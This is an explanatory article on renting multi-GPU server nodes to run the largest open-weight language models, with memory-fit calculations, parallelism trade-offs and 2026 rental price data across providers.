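# Renting GPU nodes to run full-size open models, and the identity checks renters face

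## What full-size open models are and who rents out the machines to run them

Renting a GPU node means paying a cloud company, usually by the hour, for a server with several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Businesses and researchers rent these servers to train models, serve them to customers and run experiments. Since late 2024, they have also used them to run the largest AI models that developers publish for download. These models are too big for almost any privately owned personal machine, but a server with eight data-centre GPUs can hold many of them. Customers can then use a capable model without going through its developer, and the company renting out the server may be the only business that knows who they are. Governments have therefore considered rules on what these companies must ask their customers.

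### Open weights and mixture-of-experts models

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developer of an open-weight model puts the trained weights online. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own infrastructure, whereas customers can use a closed model only through a paid interface (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*).

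Licence terms for open-weight models vary, and not all of the licences are open source. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its V4 models under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to DeepSeek's model card. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, added a condition to that licence for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2", according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Its successor, Kimi K3, has its own licence.

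Nearly all of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In a "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. Most layers of an MoE model instead contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs.

Kimi K3 can serve as a worked example. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, the model has 93 layers, and all but one of them are MoE layers with 896 experts each. The router picks 16 of the 896 for each token, and two "shared" experts process every token regardless. The dimensions on the card imply that each routed expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. Multiply that by 896 experts and 92 layers and the result is 2.72 trillion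 parameters, nearly all of the model's 2.8 trillion. The 16 chosen experts per layer come to only about 49 billion. The remaining parts, which every token uses, bring the active count to the 104 billion on the card. (Leung's article gives roughly 50 billion active parameters, which is close to the routed experts alone.)

The total count sets the memory requirement because the choice of experts changes with each token and layer, and nobody knows it in advance. A server answering many requests at once soon uses most of the experts. Experts can stay on disk until needed, but loading them is slow. K3's chosen experts for a single token take up about 26 gigabytes in the published format, so a disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second would need more than two seconds per token if none were already in memory.

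For each token, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For K3 that is about 208 billion operations per token, compared with 5.6 trillion for a dense model of the same size. Developers can change the total and active parameter counts separately. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters. Its designers used 256 routed experts, up from 192 in its predecessor, and the total parameter count grew while the active count stayed at 33 billion.

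### What "full-size" and "unquantized" mean

A model's size in bytes also depends on how many bits store each parameter. BF16 uses 16 bits, or two bytes, and was for years the usual format for published weights. FP8 uses one byte, which halves the memory but rounds each number more coarsely. The 4-bit formats, such as MXFP4, INT4 and Nvidia's NVFP4, allow only sixteen values per number, so they also store a scale factor for each small group of parameters to reduce rounding error.

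Running a model full-size and unquantized means running all of its parameters at the precision in which the developer released them. The smaller models that often share a famous model's name are not full-size. DeepSeek, for example, published "distilled" versions of its R1 model, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which it had trained on the large model's outputs. A copy is quantized if someone has rounded its parameters to fewer bits after release. DeepSeek released V3 in FP8, so an FP8 copy counts as unquantized, but Nvidia's FP4 copy does not. The FP4 copy appeals to renters because it can run on fewer GPUs. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3*, a deployment recipe for the widely used vLLM serving software, lists four Nvidia B200 GPUs for the FP4 copy and eight H200s for the original. NVIDIA (2026) has published a similar 4-bit copy of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro.

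Under this definition, a renter who runs Kimi K3's weights as published is running the model unquantized, even though those weights are 4-bit. Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training, in which the model learns with the rounding in place, from the fine-tuning stage onward.

问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, calculates that 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 5.6 terabytes in BF16 and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The actual K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, explains most of the difference from the 4-bit figure. Moonshot AI compressed the routed experts, with one scale factor for every 32 parameters, but left the attention layers, the shared experts and some smaller parts uncompressed. With an 8-bit scale factor, the 2.72 trillion expert parameters take 4.25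 bits each, or 1.45 terabytes. About 55 billion other parameters at two bytes each add 0.11 terabytes, for a total of 1.56, which matches the download.

### How large the open frontier has become

Five releases trace the growth of the largest open-weight models.

| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active per token | Released precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024, January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | FP8 |
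| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | FP8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 (preview), August 2026 (final) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | FP4 experts, FP8 elsewhere |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | MXFP4 experts, other parts uncompressed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | compressed; see below |

The DeepSeek dates come from the release list of DeepSeek (2026). *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the Kimi K2 counts, and NVIDIA's catalogue gives V4 Pro's mixed format. V4 Pro's parameter count is unsettled, as SemiAnalysis notes that the model card for the final version lists 1.7 trillion, compared with 1.6 trillion for the preview.

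In the nineteen months between V3 and K3, the largest open model grew about fourfold in parameters. Its size in bytes grew much less, from roughly 0.67 to 1.56 terabytes, because developers moved from 8-bit to 4-bit weights. Renters pay for memory in bytes, so the growth in parameters overstates how much harder these models have become to host.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3. Moonshot AI launched it on 24 October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights on 5 November. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) describes it as K3 with much more post-training and no new pretraining. Its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, has an "8-bit precision" tag (Moonshot AI, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). The site also attaches that tag to some models with packed 4-bit weights, so a renter should check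 the file sizes before choosing a machine.

No open-weight model larger than K3 appears to have come out by early December 2026. Both Leung and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper with a census of model designs, called K3 the largest open-weight model at its release. The nearest known rival was a planned model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Constantin (2026), in *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*, reported in July that the company was building it with 2.7 trillion parameters, slightly fewer than K3 has. Huxiu reports that Moonshot AI intends its next flagship to be larger than K3.

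There are also many models to choose from below the top. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model has one trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Kimi K2.6 has one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and comes in INT4 (4-bit) format, according to allthings.how's *Kimi K2.6*. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* also tracks MiniMax M3, with 428 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 397 billion.

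### The eight-GPU node

The standard machine for models of this class is the eight-GPU node, a single server with eight data-centre GPUs, two CPUs, a large main memory and fast disks. Each GPU has its own high-speed memory. Together, the eight memories must hold the model and its KV cache, which stores data about the text the model has already processed.

The eight GPUs share the work on every token. In the most common arrangement, tensor parallelism, the serving software cuts each large matrix into eight slices and gives one to each GPU. Each GPU multiplies its slice, and then all eight exchange partial results before the next step. This happens in every layer, so the links between the GPUs must be very fast. Nvidia's link, NVLink, moves data many times faster than the network between separate computers, so eight GPUs in separate machines are a poor substitute for a node. vLLM's default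 configuration for DeepSeek V3 is one node of eight H200s, and its recipe also covers nodes of eight AMD GPUs.

Hardware recommendations for Kimi K3 differ. Dell's copy of the model card lists one compatible Dell platform, the XE9780, a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. Moonshot AI itself recommends "supernodes" of 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis. A cluster that size makes sense for a company with many simultaneous users, but a single renter just needs to know whether the weights fit in a machine's memory.

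### Who rents out nodes, and on what terms

Three kinds of business rent out eight-GPU nodes. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and GPUs are one of hundreds of products they sell. Their new customers often have no allowance for the biggest GPU machines and must apply for one. Neoclouds, such as Lambda, CoreWeave and Nebius, mainly rent out GPUs. Some concentrate on long contracts for thousands of GPUs, while Lambda also lets individual customers start a single node from a web page.

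A GPU marketplace rents out machines that belong to other people. On Vast.ai, the best-known one, the owners (called hosts) list their hardware and set a price, and the platform handles payment and gives the renter access to a software container on the host's machine. Listings range from a single gaming card in someone's house to full data-centre nodes. RunPod fits both of the last two categories, because it has sold a "Secure Cloud" in partner companies' data centres alongside a "Community Cloud" of machines from individual hosts.

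All of them quote prices per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour, so an eight-GPU node costs eight times the quoted figure per hour. With on-demand rental, the simplest kind, the customer starts a machine when one is free, stops it at will and pays for the time in between. Interruptible rental, which hyperscalers call "spot", costs less because the provider can take the machine back at short notice. Amazon normally gives two minutes' warning, and on Vast.ai a higher bid from another customer can pause the job. Even a short interruption can cause a long delay for a very large model, since the renter may have to load a terabyte or more of weights again on a new machine. Reserved rental means committing to a machine for a fixed period, often months or years, in return for a lower rate or guaranteed availability. Amazon also sells shorter reservations, starting at a day.

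### Why rent a node when the same model is for sale by the token

Most people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company a low price per token instead of renting a GPU. Moonshot AI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3 at launch, and Huxiu reports prices of $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro. A rented node costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the hosted service is nearly always cheaper for occasional use. People who rent generally want something that hosted access does not provide.

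Renting a node can give customers more privacy than using a hosted model. Every prompt to a hosted model passes through the operator's software, which a law firm or hospital may be unwilling or unable to allow. On a rented node, the customer runs the software, and prompts need never reach the model's developer. Whoever controls the physical machine could still, in principle, inspect its memory, which is a greater concern with an unknown marketplace host than with a large company under contract.

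Researchers worry that hosted models change. DeepSeek's release list shows five updates to V3 between March and December 2025, and a hosting company can also switch to a more heavily quantized copy without telling anyone. An experiment on downloaded weights, with fixed software and settings, is much easier for someone else to repeat. Renting also lets a customer run modified weights, such as a model fine-tuned on private documents or one with its trained refusals removed. Some hosting companies accept customers' own weights, but at the size of K3 this usually means paying for dedicated GPUs, which is effectively the same as renting a node.

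The last reason is control over logging and filtering. The operator of a hosted service can keep records of prompts, block some requests and close the accounts of customers who break its rules. On a rented node, the customer decides whether to keep logs or filter requests. This control is equally useful to a security team testing attacks on its own systems and to someone planning a real attack. The rental company ordinarily sees an account, a payment, and the machine's power use and network traffic, but not what the customer asks the model to do.

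## Calculating which rented node a model fits on

A renter can use published figures to estimate whether a model fits on a node before paying for it. Besides the weights and the KV cache, the sum has to include some working space for the serving software:

memory needed = weights + (cache per token × tokens held) + working overhead

The weights usually take up by far the most memory. The memory left for the cache determines how many people can use the model at once and how long their conversations can be.

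### The weights of DeepSeek V3

DeepSeek V3 is a simple first example because nearly all of its 671 billion parameters take up one byte each, so the weights need about 671 GB. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory and its H200 has 141 GB. Spheron, a GPU cloud, lists the totals for eight as 640 GB and 1,128 GB. Eight H100s are therefore about 31 GB short for the weights alone, while eight H200s have about 457 GB to spare.

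The documentation for SGLang, another widely used serving program, matches this sum. It recommends one node of eight H200s, eight B200s or eight AMD MI300Xs for the FP8 weights, or two nodes of H100s. It also lists 4-bit copies that fit on eight H100s, but those are quantized.

DeepSeek served its model on far more hardware than the minimum. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using at least 32 GPUs to read prompts and at least 320 to generate answers, with each of the 320 holding one expert per layer. This is efficient for a company with heavy traffic, but a single renter doesn't need it.

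Working overhead is harder to calculate. It includes intermediate results, buffers for exchanging data between GPUs and memory lost to fragmentation. Serving programs let users cap the share of each GPU's memory they use, and the configurations in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* set this cap between 80% and 95%. The estimates below assume a 90% cap, with 3 GB of that set aside on each GPU for intermediate results. On an H200, this leaves about 124 GB for weights and cache.

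### The KV cache

When a model generates a token, its attention layers compare that token with all the earlier ones. For this they need two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The KV cache stores them so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, which are parallel units that each make their own comparison. With a separate key and value of 128 numbers for every head, the cache would grow by 32,768 numbers per layer for each token. V3 avoids this with multi-head latent attention (MLA). It compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one vector of 512 numbers and stores another 64 numbers that carry the token's position. That makes 576 numbers per layer. V3 has 61 layers, and each number takes two bytes in BF16:

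576 × 61 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 KB per token

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the model's hardware needs, gives the same 70 KB. It lists 516 KB for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B and 327 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, although both have fewer parameters than V3.

A conversation of 131,072 tokens, the longest DeepSeek trained V3 to handle, takes up about 9.2 GB of memory with V3 and would take 68 GB with LLaMA-3.1 405B. Without compression, V3 would need 524 GB, more than the weights leave free on eight H200s.

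### How splitting the model affects the cache

In the usual arrangement, a node can hold about four long conversations, although dividing its 457 GB of free memory by the 9.2 GB each one needs gives about fifty.

With tensor parallelism, each H200 holds about 84 GB of V3's weights and handles 16 of the 128 attention heads. But all the heads read the same compressed vector, so every GPU needs the whole cache. NVIDIA's *Helix Parallelism in TensorRT-LLM* explains that, with MLA, splitting attention across even two GPUs duplicates the full cache. A 9.2 GB conversation therefore takes up 9.2 GB of the about 40 GB left on each of the eight GPUs after weights and overhead.

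Serving programs offer two ways around this. One is data-parallel attention, in which each GPU handles the attention for its own set of conversations and keeps only their caches, while the experts stay spread across the node. Every GPU then needs all of the attention weights instead of an eighth of them. The matrix sizes in DeepSeek's report imply about 11 GB of attention weights, so each GPU must hold roughly 10 GB more. The remaining 30 GB on each GPU holds three long conversations.

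Decode context parallelism splits each conversation across the GPUs instead. In SGLang's version, the GPUs take turns storing tokens, so with eight GPUs each one holds every eighth token. Each GPU computes attention over its own share, and the software merges the partial results into the exact attention result. vLLM (2026) has a similar feature, which users turn on with one extra argument.

| Arrangement on eight H200s | Where one conversation's cache is stored | V3 conversations of 131,072 tokens |
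|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | full copy on every GPU | about 4 |
| Data-parallel attention | full copy on one GPU | about 24 |
| Decode context parallelism | one eighth on each GPU | about 34 |

These are estimates from the assumptions above, and different memory settings would change them. vLLM's *DeepSeek V3* says data-parallel attention gives roughly eight times the cache capacity, compared with six times in the table. Its figure is for newer AMD GPUs with 288 GB each, where the extra attention weights take up a smaller share of memory.

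Storing the cache in FP8 would roughly double all three counts. It rounds the stored keys and values but leaves the weights as released. Most conversations are also much shorter than 131,072 tokens. Even plain tensor parallelism leaves room for nearly 140 conversations of 4,096 tokens each.

### Why a BF16 copy of V3 is no better

Some people convert V3 to BF16 because they think BF16 is the "full" version. This doubles the weights to 1.34 TB, which is too much for eight H200s. SGLang recommends two nodes of H200s or MI300Xs, or four nodes of H100s.

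Converting V3's weights from FP8 to BF16 adds no information. V3's FP8 format, E4M3, uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the binary digits after the leading 1. BF16 has eight exponent bits and seven digit bits, so it can represent every E4M3 number exactly. For example, with a scale factor of 1, a weight of 0.3 falls between the E4M3 values 0.28125 and 0.3125, and the published file contains the closer one, 0.3125. Converting that to BF16 gives 0.3125 again.

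The missing detail was in the 32-bit master copy of the weights that DeepSeek kept during training, which isn't part of the FP8 release. Converting the release to BF16 can even lose a little accuracy, because the software multiplies each block of 128 by 128 weights by a shared scale factor and rounds the results to fit BF16. A BF16 copy is still useful on older chips such as Nvidia's A100, which can't do FP8 arithmetic, and SGLang lists four nodes of A100s for it.

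### Which models fit on which nodes

Newer models mix several number formats, so file size is a better guide than parameter count. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 1.6 TB. vLLM gives the actual size as about 865 GB for the preview and 893 GB for the final version, which includes an extra module for drafting several tokens at once. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* gives 832 GiB for the final version, which is the same size in binary units (one GiB is about 1.074 GB). Hyperstack, another GPU cloud, measured the Kimi K3 download at 1,560.94 GB.

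The table compares these sizes with the total memory of each node. "Fits" means the weights take up less than 70% of the memory, and "little room" means 70% to 90%.

| Model and size of weights | 8×H100, 640 GB | 8×H200, 1,128 GB | 8×B200, 1,400 GB | 8×B300, 2,100 GB | 8×MI300X, 1,536 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, 671 GB | needs two nodes | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 893 GB | needs two nodes | fits with little room | fits | fits | fits by size, but see below |
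| Kimi K3, 1,561 GB | needs more than two nodes | needs two nodes | needs two nodes | fits with little room | needs two nodes by size |

The B200 and B300 totals come from NVIDIA's specifications. Spheron lists 1,536 GB for eight B200s, but using that higher figure wouldn't change any entry. The MI300X has 192 GB per GPU, so eight of them have 1,536 GB, only 25 GB less than K3 needs.

V4 Pro is a tight fit on eight H200s. Each GPU holds about 112 GB of weights, which leaves about 15 GB for cache and intermediate results if the software may use 90% of the memory, or about 22 GB if it may use 95%. This is enough because V4 Pro's cache at a million tokens is a tenth the size of the earlier DeepSeek V3.2's. NVIDIA's configuration serves the full context of 1,048,576 tokens on one such node and has room for about 3.1 million tokens, or about three conversations of maximum length. vLLM's configuration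 for the same machine limits the context to 800,000 tokens because it copies the non-expert weights onto every GPU.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as a model that "can barely fit" on eight B300s, even though it leaves more than 500 GB free. The cache helps explain why. According to Moonshot AI's model card, 69 of K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. These layers keep a fixed-size summary of the conversation, which vLLM likens to the ordinary cache of a few thousand tokens per layer. The cache grows only in the other 24 layers. If these store 576 numbers per token, as V3's layers do, a million-token conversation needs about 29 GB in BF16. With tensor parallelism, every GPU must hold all 29 GB. Each B300 has about 38 GB left after its share of the weights and the overhead, so the node can hold one such conversation, or two with an FP8 cache.

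NVIDIA lists 2.3 TB of memory for eight of its next-generation Rubin GPUs, only slightly more than for the B300s. In K3's format, a model with about 3.1 trillion parameters would fill three quarters of that memory. A successor much larger than K3 would therefore need a more compact format or more than one node.

Besides having enough memory, a node needs chips that the software supports. V4 Pro's files would fit on eight MI300Xs, but SGLang's *DeepSeek V4* lists that chip only for the smaller V4 Flash model, in an FP8 version. An FP8 copy of V4 Pro would take up about 1.6 TB, which is too large for the node. At launch, vLLM supported K3 on the newer MI355X but not on any older AMD chip. Like the MI300X, Nvidia's H100 and H200 lack 4-bit arithmetic, but SGLang has code that keeps V4 Pro's experts in 4 bits in memory and does the multiplication at higher precision, so the H200 node can run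 the model as released.

A model that fits on a node may still run too slowly to be useful, because speed depends on how fast the GPUs read their memory and exchange results. On eight H200s, V4 Pro takes minutes to begin its answer to a million-token prompt, according to NVIDIA. Some V4 configurations can also be unstable under steady load, according to SGLang, because they overflow a communication buffer if the operator allows too many simultaneous requests. SGLang's documentation marks a configuration as verified only if someone has run it from start to finish on real hardware, so the label is worth checking before renting.

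### What a second node requires

Two eight-GPU nodes have twice the memory of one, but they don't work like a single sixteen-GPU machine because data moves much more slowly between nodes than within one. NVIDIA's specifications list a total NVLink bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes per second inside a B200 node. The node's network connections to other machines total 0.8 terabytes per second, one eighteenth as much.

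Operators therefore try to send less data between nodes. If tensor parallelism covers all sixteen GPUs, the GPUs must exchange results about twice per layer, or about 120 times per token for V3. SGLang supports this for V3 on two H100 nodes. The alternative, pipeline parallelism, puts the first half of the layers on one node and the rest on the other. For V3, this sends one vector of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 KB, between the nodes for each token. However, one node has to wait for the other unless there are enough requests to keep both busy.

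Lambda's instructions for running Kimi K3 on two B200 nodes use tensor parallelism within each node and pipeline parallelism between them. Both nodes must belong to the same cluster and be connected by an InfiniBand or RoCE network, which lets one machine write into another's memory without going through its operating system. Two cheap nodes from unrelated marketplace hosts would have no such connection. The nodes also need shared storage with about 1.9 TB free, so that both can read the same copy of the weights.

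Both nodes have to run matching software. Lambda uses a pre-release vLLM image made for K3 and runs the same launch command on each node, with a different rank number and the address of the main node. One node accepts requests while the other works in the background. On B200s, several default optimisations must be turned off, or the whole group freezes the first time the nodes try to exchange data. Slow loading can also make the launch fail, because GPUs that finish early may time out waiting for the others. Lambda sets this time limit to an hour, and SGLang recommends the same for V3.

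Two H200 nodes have 2,256 GB, enough for the weights of Moonshot AI's K3, but NVIDIA's recipe for the model uses four to serve the full million-token context. Two H100 nodes have only 1,280 GB, too little for the weights. Three would have 1,920 GB, but K3's 896 experts per layer can't be split evenly across 24 GPUs. Hyperstack ran the model on four H100 nodes, where each of the 32 GPUs can hold 28 experts per layer.

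## What price data show about the hourly cost and availability of a node

In early November 2026, eight H200s, enough to run DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost about $37 an hour at the median advertised price in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). Eight B300s, enough to run Kimi K3, cost about $75. Nearly four weeks later, the same nodes cost $55 and $87 an hour at the prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices were changing quickly, but the two sources also measure different things. For part of the year, renters had trouble finding an available node at any price.

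### What each kind of price measures

Sarı tracks advertised rates, the prices on providers' websites, at 75 providers. He takes each provider's median for the month and then the median across providers, so a company with hundreds of listings counts no more than a company with one. The index leaves out privately negotiated prices and includes machines that are out of stock. On 5 November, H200 listings ranged from $2.09 per GPU-hour at the cloud company Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure.

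Advertised prices can stay the same while the market changes. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a spring 2026 report, explains that most on-demand providers set a fixed price and rarely adjust it. They cut it if too many GPUs sit idle and raise it if customers have rented them all. A provider's price therefore stays flat for months and then jumps. Between jumps, the share of GPUs in use is a better guide to demand than the price.

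Transaction indices use the prices of completed rentals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares one with advertised rates. On 16 October, the transaction index for H100s at neoclouds was $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the preliminary median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers that week was $3.53. The index was 22% lower, but that isn't the discount customers received, because the two figures cover different rentals over different periods. The index also gives more weight to high-volume rentals. Large customers often pay less per GPU, so someone renting one node may pay more than the index price.

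Buyers and providers negotiate contract rates privately, so data on them come from surveys. SemiAnalysis, which says that most GPU rentals by value are negotiated this way, surveys more than 100 market participants each month and publishes the range that covers the middle half of prices. The published ranges assume that the customer pays 25% in advance for a term of three months or longer. They are useful to a company that wants a node for a year, but someone who wants one for an afternoon can't get the same rate.

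Marketplace listings show what hosts are asking at a given moment. Of these measures, they are the closest to what an individual renter sees, but there may be very few of them. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collects prices from RunPod and Vast.ai once a day. On 14 November, it counted 13 offers for the H200, four for the main version of the H100 and one for the B300. With so few offers, a single host can change the "typical" price by listing or withdrawing a machine.

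Some indices combine several kinds of data. Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index that draws on 3.5 million price points from rental platforms and adjusts for differences between machines. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average that gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. For the H100, the average also includes data from the contract survey. The result tracks the market, but it isn't a price at which anyone can rent.

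### What eight GPUs cost in November 2026

The table multiplies three sets of prices by eight, with the price per GPU-hour in parentheses.

| Node | Median advertised rate, early November | Typical marketplace price, 14 November | "Implied" price, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×H100 | $31.36 ($3.92) | $22.69 ($2.84) | $23.60 ($2.95) |
| 8×H200 | $36.88 ($4.61) | $36.86 ($4.61) | $55.04 ($6.88) |
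| 8×B200 | $63.92 ($7.99) | $90.08 ($11.26) | $76.16 ($9.52) |
| 8×B300 | $74.56 ($9.32) | $85.02 ($10.63) | $86.80 ($10.85) |

The advertised medians come from Sarı and the marketplace prices from overfeed.news. The last column comes from EconoTimes, which calls the figures "implied" rental prices without naming the index or explaining how it works. These figures may not be transaction prices.

The implied price is about 25% below the advertised median for the H100, but above it by 16% for the B300, 19% for the B200 and 49% for the H200. Out-of-date listings could explain some of this. If a provider still lists H200s at $4.61 after running out, the listing lowers the advertised median, while customers who need an H200 have to pay more elsewhere. The dates also matter, since the implied H200 price rose 14.7% in the last week.

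According to the previous section's memory calculations, DeepSeek V3 needs either one H200 node at $37 to $55 an hour or two H100 nodes at a combined $47 to $63. Kimi K3 needs one B300 node at $75 to $87, two H200 nodes at a combined $74 to $110, or two B200 nodes at a combined $128 to $152. These ranges cover both advertised and implied prices. The B300 has the highest price per GPU, but one B300 node is among the cheapest ways to hold K3, and the renter doesn't have to connect two machines.

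Eight AMD MI300Xs cost $23.36 an hour at Sarı's median of $2.92 per GPU-hour and have more memory than eight H200s, so they look like good value for running DeepSeek V3. No MI300X listing in the index was marked as available on 5 November, but the stock status of 84% of them was unknown, so some of those machines may have been available to rent.

Hyperscalers charge much more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* lists a Google Cloud server with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour, or $11.06 per GPU, nearly three times the advertised median in November. Unlike the figures in the table, the $88.49 price is for a whole node. At Azure's rate of $13.78 per GPU, eight H200s would cost about $110 an hour.

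Renters who can commit to a longer period or tolerate interruptions pay less. Sarı's median rate for the B300 was $5.02 per GPU-hour reserved (about $40 per hour for a node) and $9.32 per GPU-hour on demand. The two medians come from different groups of providers, and the reserved one mixes short and long commitments, so a customer's actual savings may differ. The comparison for interruptible machines is more reliable because it matches prices from the same provider, GPU and month. The typical discount was about 46% for both the group of chips that includes the H100 and H200 and the group that includes the B200 and B300. This discount doesn't account for time lost to interruptions.

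### Why the cheapest listing is not a node price

Many price trackers prominently display the lowest price for each chip. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, for example, has listed an H100 at $0.158 per GPU-hour and an H200 at $1.00. At those rates, an eight-GPU node would cost $1.26 or $8.00 an hour, a small fraction of what any of the broader measures indicate.

Some of these prices may not be real. On 3 December, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed an MI300X, an H200 and a much less powerful RTX PRO 6000 on RunPod, all at $0.50 an hour. The H200 was 86% below its usual price. Chips this different are unlikely to have the same market price, so the figure could be a placeholder or a data error.

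A genuine low price may also be for a single GPU. On 14 November, the cheapest H200 that overfeed.news found on Vast.ai cost $1.98 an hour, less than half the typical $4.61. If the host has only one or two GPUs at that price, they are too few for DeepSeek V3. Renting one H200 from each of eight hosts doesn't help either, because the GPUs would have no NVLink between them. Even seven available GPUs in a suitable server are not enough if another customer is using the eighth.

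A machine with eight GPUs can still have too little memory for a full-size model. The December tracker listed one on Vast.ai for $3.74 an hour in total. Its eight RTX 4090 gaming cards had 384 GB of memory combined, far too little for DeepSeek V3's 671 GB. A renter needs to check the chip, the number of GPUs in the same server, the total price and whether the machine is free now.

The marketplace column in the table above has the same weakness. overfeed.news reports prices per GPU and doesn't show how many offers were for complete nodes. Its cheapest B200 was on RunPod's Community Cloud at $5.98 an hour, or $47.84 for eight, but RunPod may not have had eight together. Lambda is also missing from that comparison. The December tracker advertises coverage of Lambda and Nebius, but its 82 verified listings came from five other providers. Lambda and Nebius may have had no machines to rent, or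 the tracker may have been unable to verify their prices.

### How much rents rose in 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Those prices are the midpoints of the ranges in its survey, which rose from $1.45–1.95 to $2.00–2.70. But its composite H100 index fell slightly over the same months, from $2.84 to $2.80.

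Rents for newer chips rose faster. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reported that the B200 price on an index from the company Ornn rose 114% in about six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95. Over the same period, the gap between the B200 and the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80, which implies that the H200 price rose about 55%, from $2.03 to $3.15.

By late November, the going rate for an H200 was $6.53 an hour, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the rental market (Parekh, 2026). *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, from the Chinese business site 钛媒体, reports the same figure as an actual transaction price. Ornn's index also tracks completed deals. If the $6.53 comes from Ornn, H200 rents have risen 222% since March. Using Sarı's advertised median of $4.61 as the end point would reduce the rise to 127%, a difference of about 95 percentage points.

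Long-run averages can also mislead because the mix of GPUs changes. Sarı's median for the newest group, which consists of the B200, B300, MI300X and RTX 5090, rose 157%, from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The MI300X was probably the only one of these widely available to rent in October 2024. The November 2026 figure is the midpoint between the MI300X at $2.92 and the B200 at $7.99. Much of the rise therefore reflects the arrival of more expensive chips, and the MI300X itself costs only moderately more than the group's median two years earlier.

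SemiAnalysis attributes the increase early in the year mainly to demand from AI coding agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models. Memory chips also became much more expensive, which raised the price of new servers and led some operators to delay or cancel purchases. Tunguz links jumps in the B200 price to major AI model releases. That evidence is weaker, because companies release models so often that many jumps would fall near a release by chance.

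### The spring shortage

In early 2026, customers often could not get a GPU node even by paying more. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand machines had sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers who had one were keeping it despite price increases. Its price history lists H100 on-demand rental as "Sold Out" for February, March and April.

SemiAnalysis also reported that when it looked for eight nodes of H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had nothing left. Some of the biggest neoclouds had stopped renting out single nodes, and some customers were subletting parts of their clusters. On Amazon, customers were competing for interruptible B200 machines at $14 per GPU-hour, or $112 an hour for a node. That is 75% more than November's median advertised rate for non-interruptible B200s.

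This is strong evidence that the market was tight, although it comes from a firm that sells price data and helps arrange rentals. RunPod also wrote about scarce supply in 2026, but it cited SemiAnalysis' contract prices, so its account adds little independent evidence. Some renters could still get a node when the market was "sold out", because on-demand machines become free whenever another customer stops using one. A person who needs a node for a few hours can wait for that more easily than a company that needs 64 GPUs for a month.

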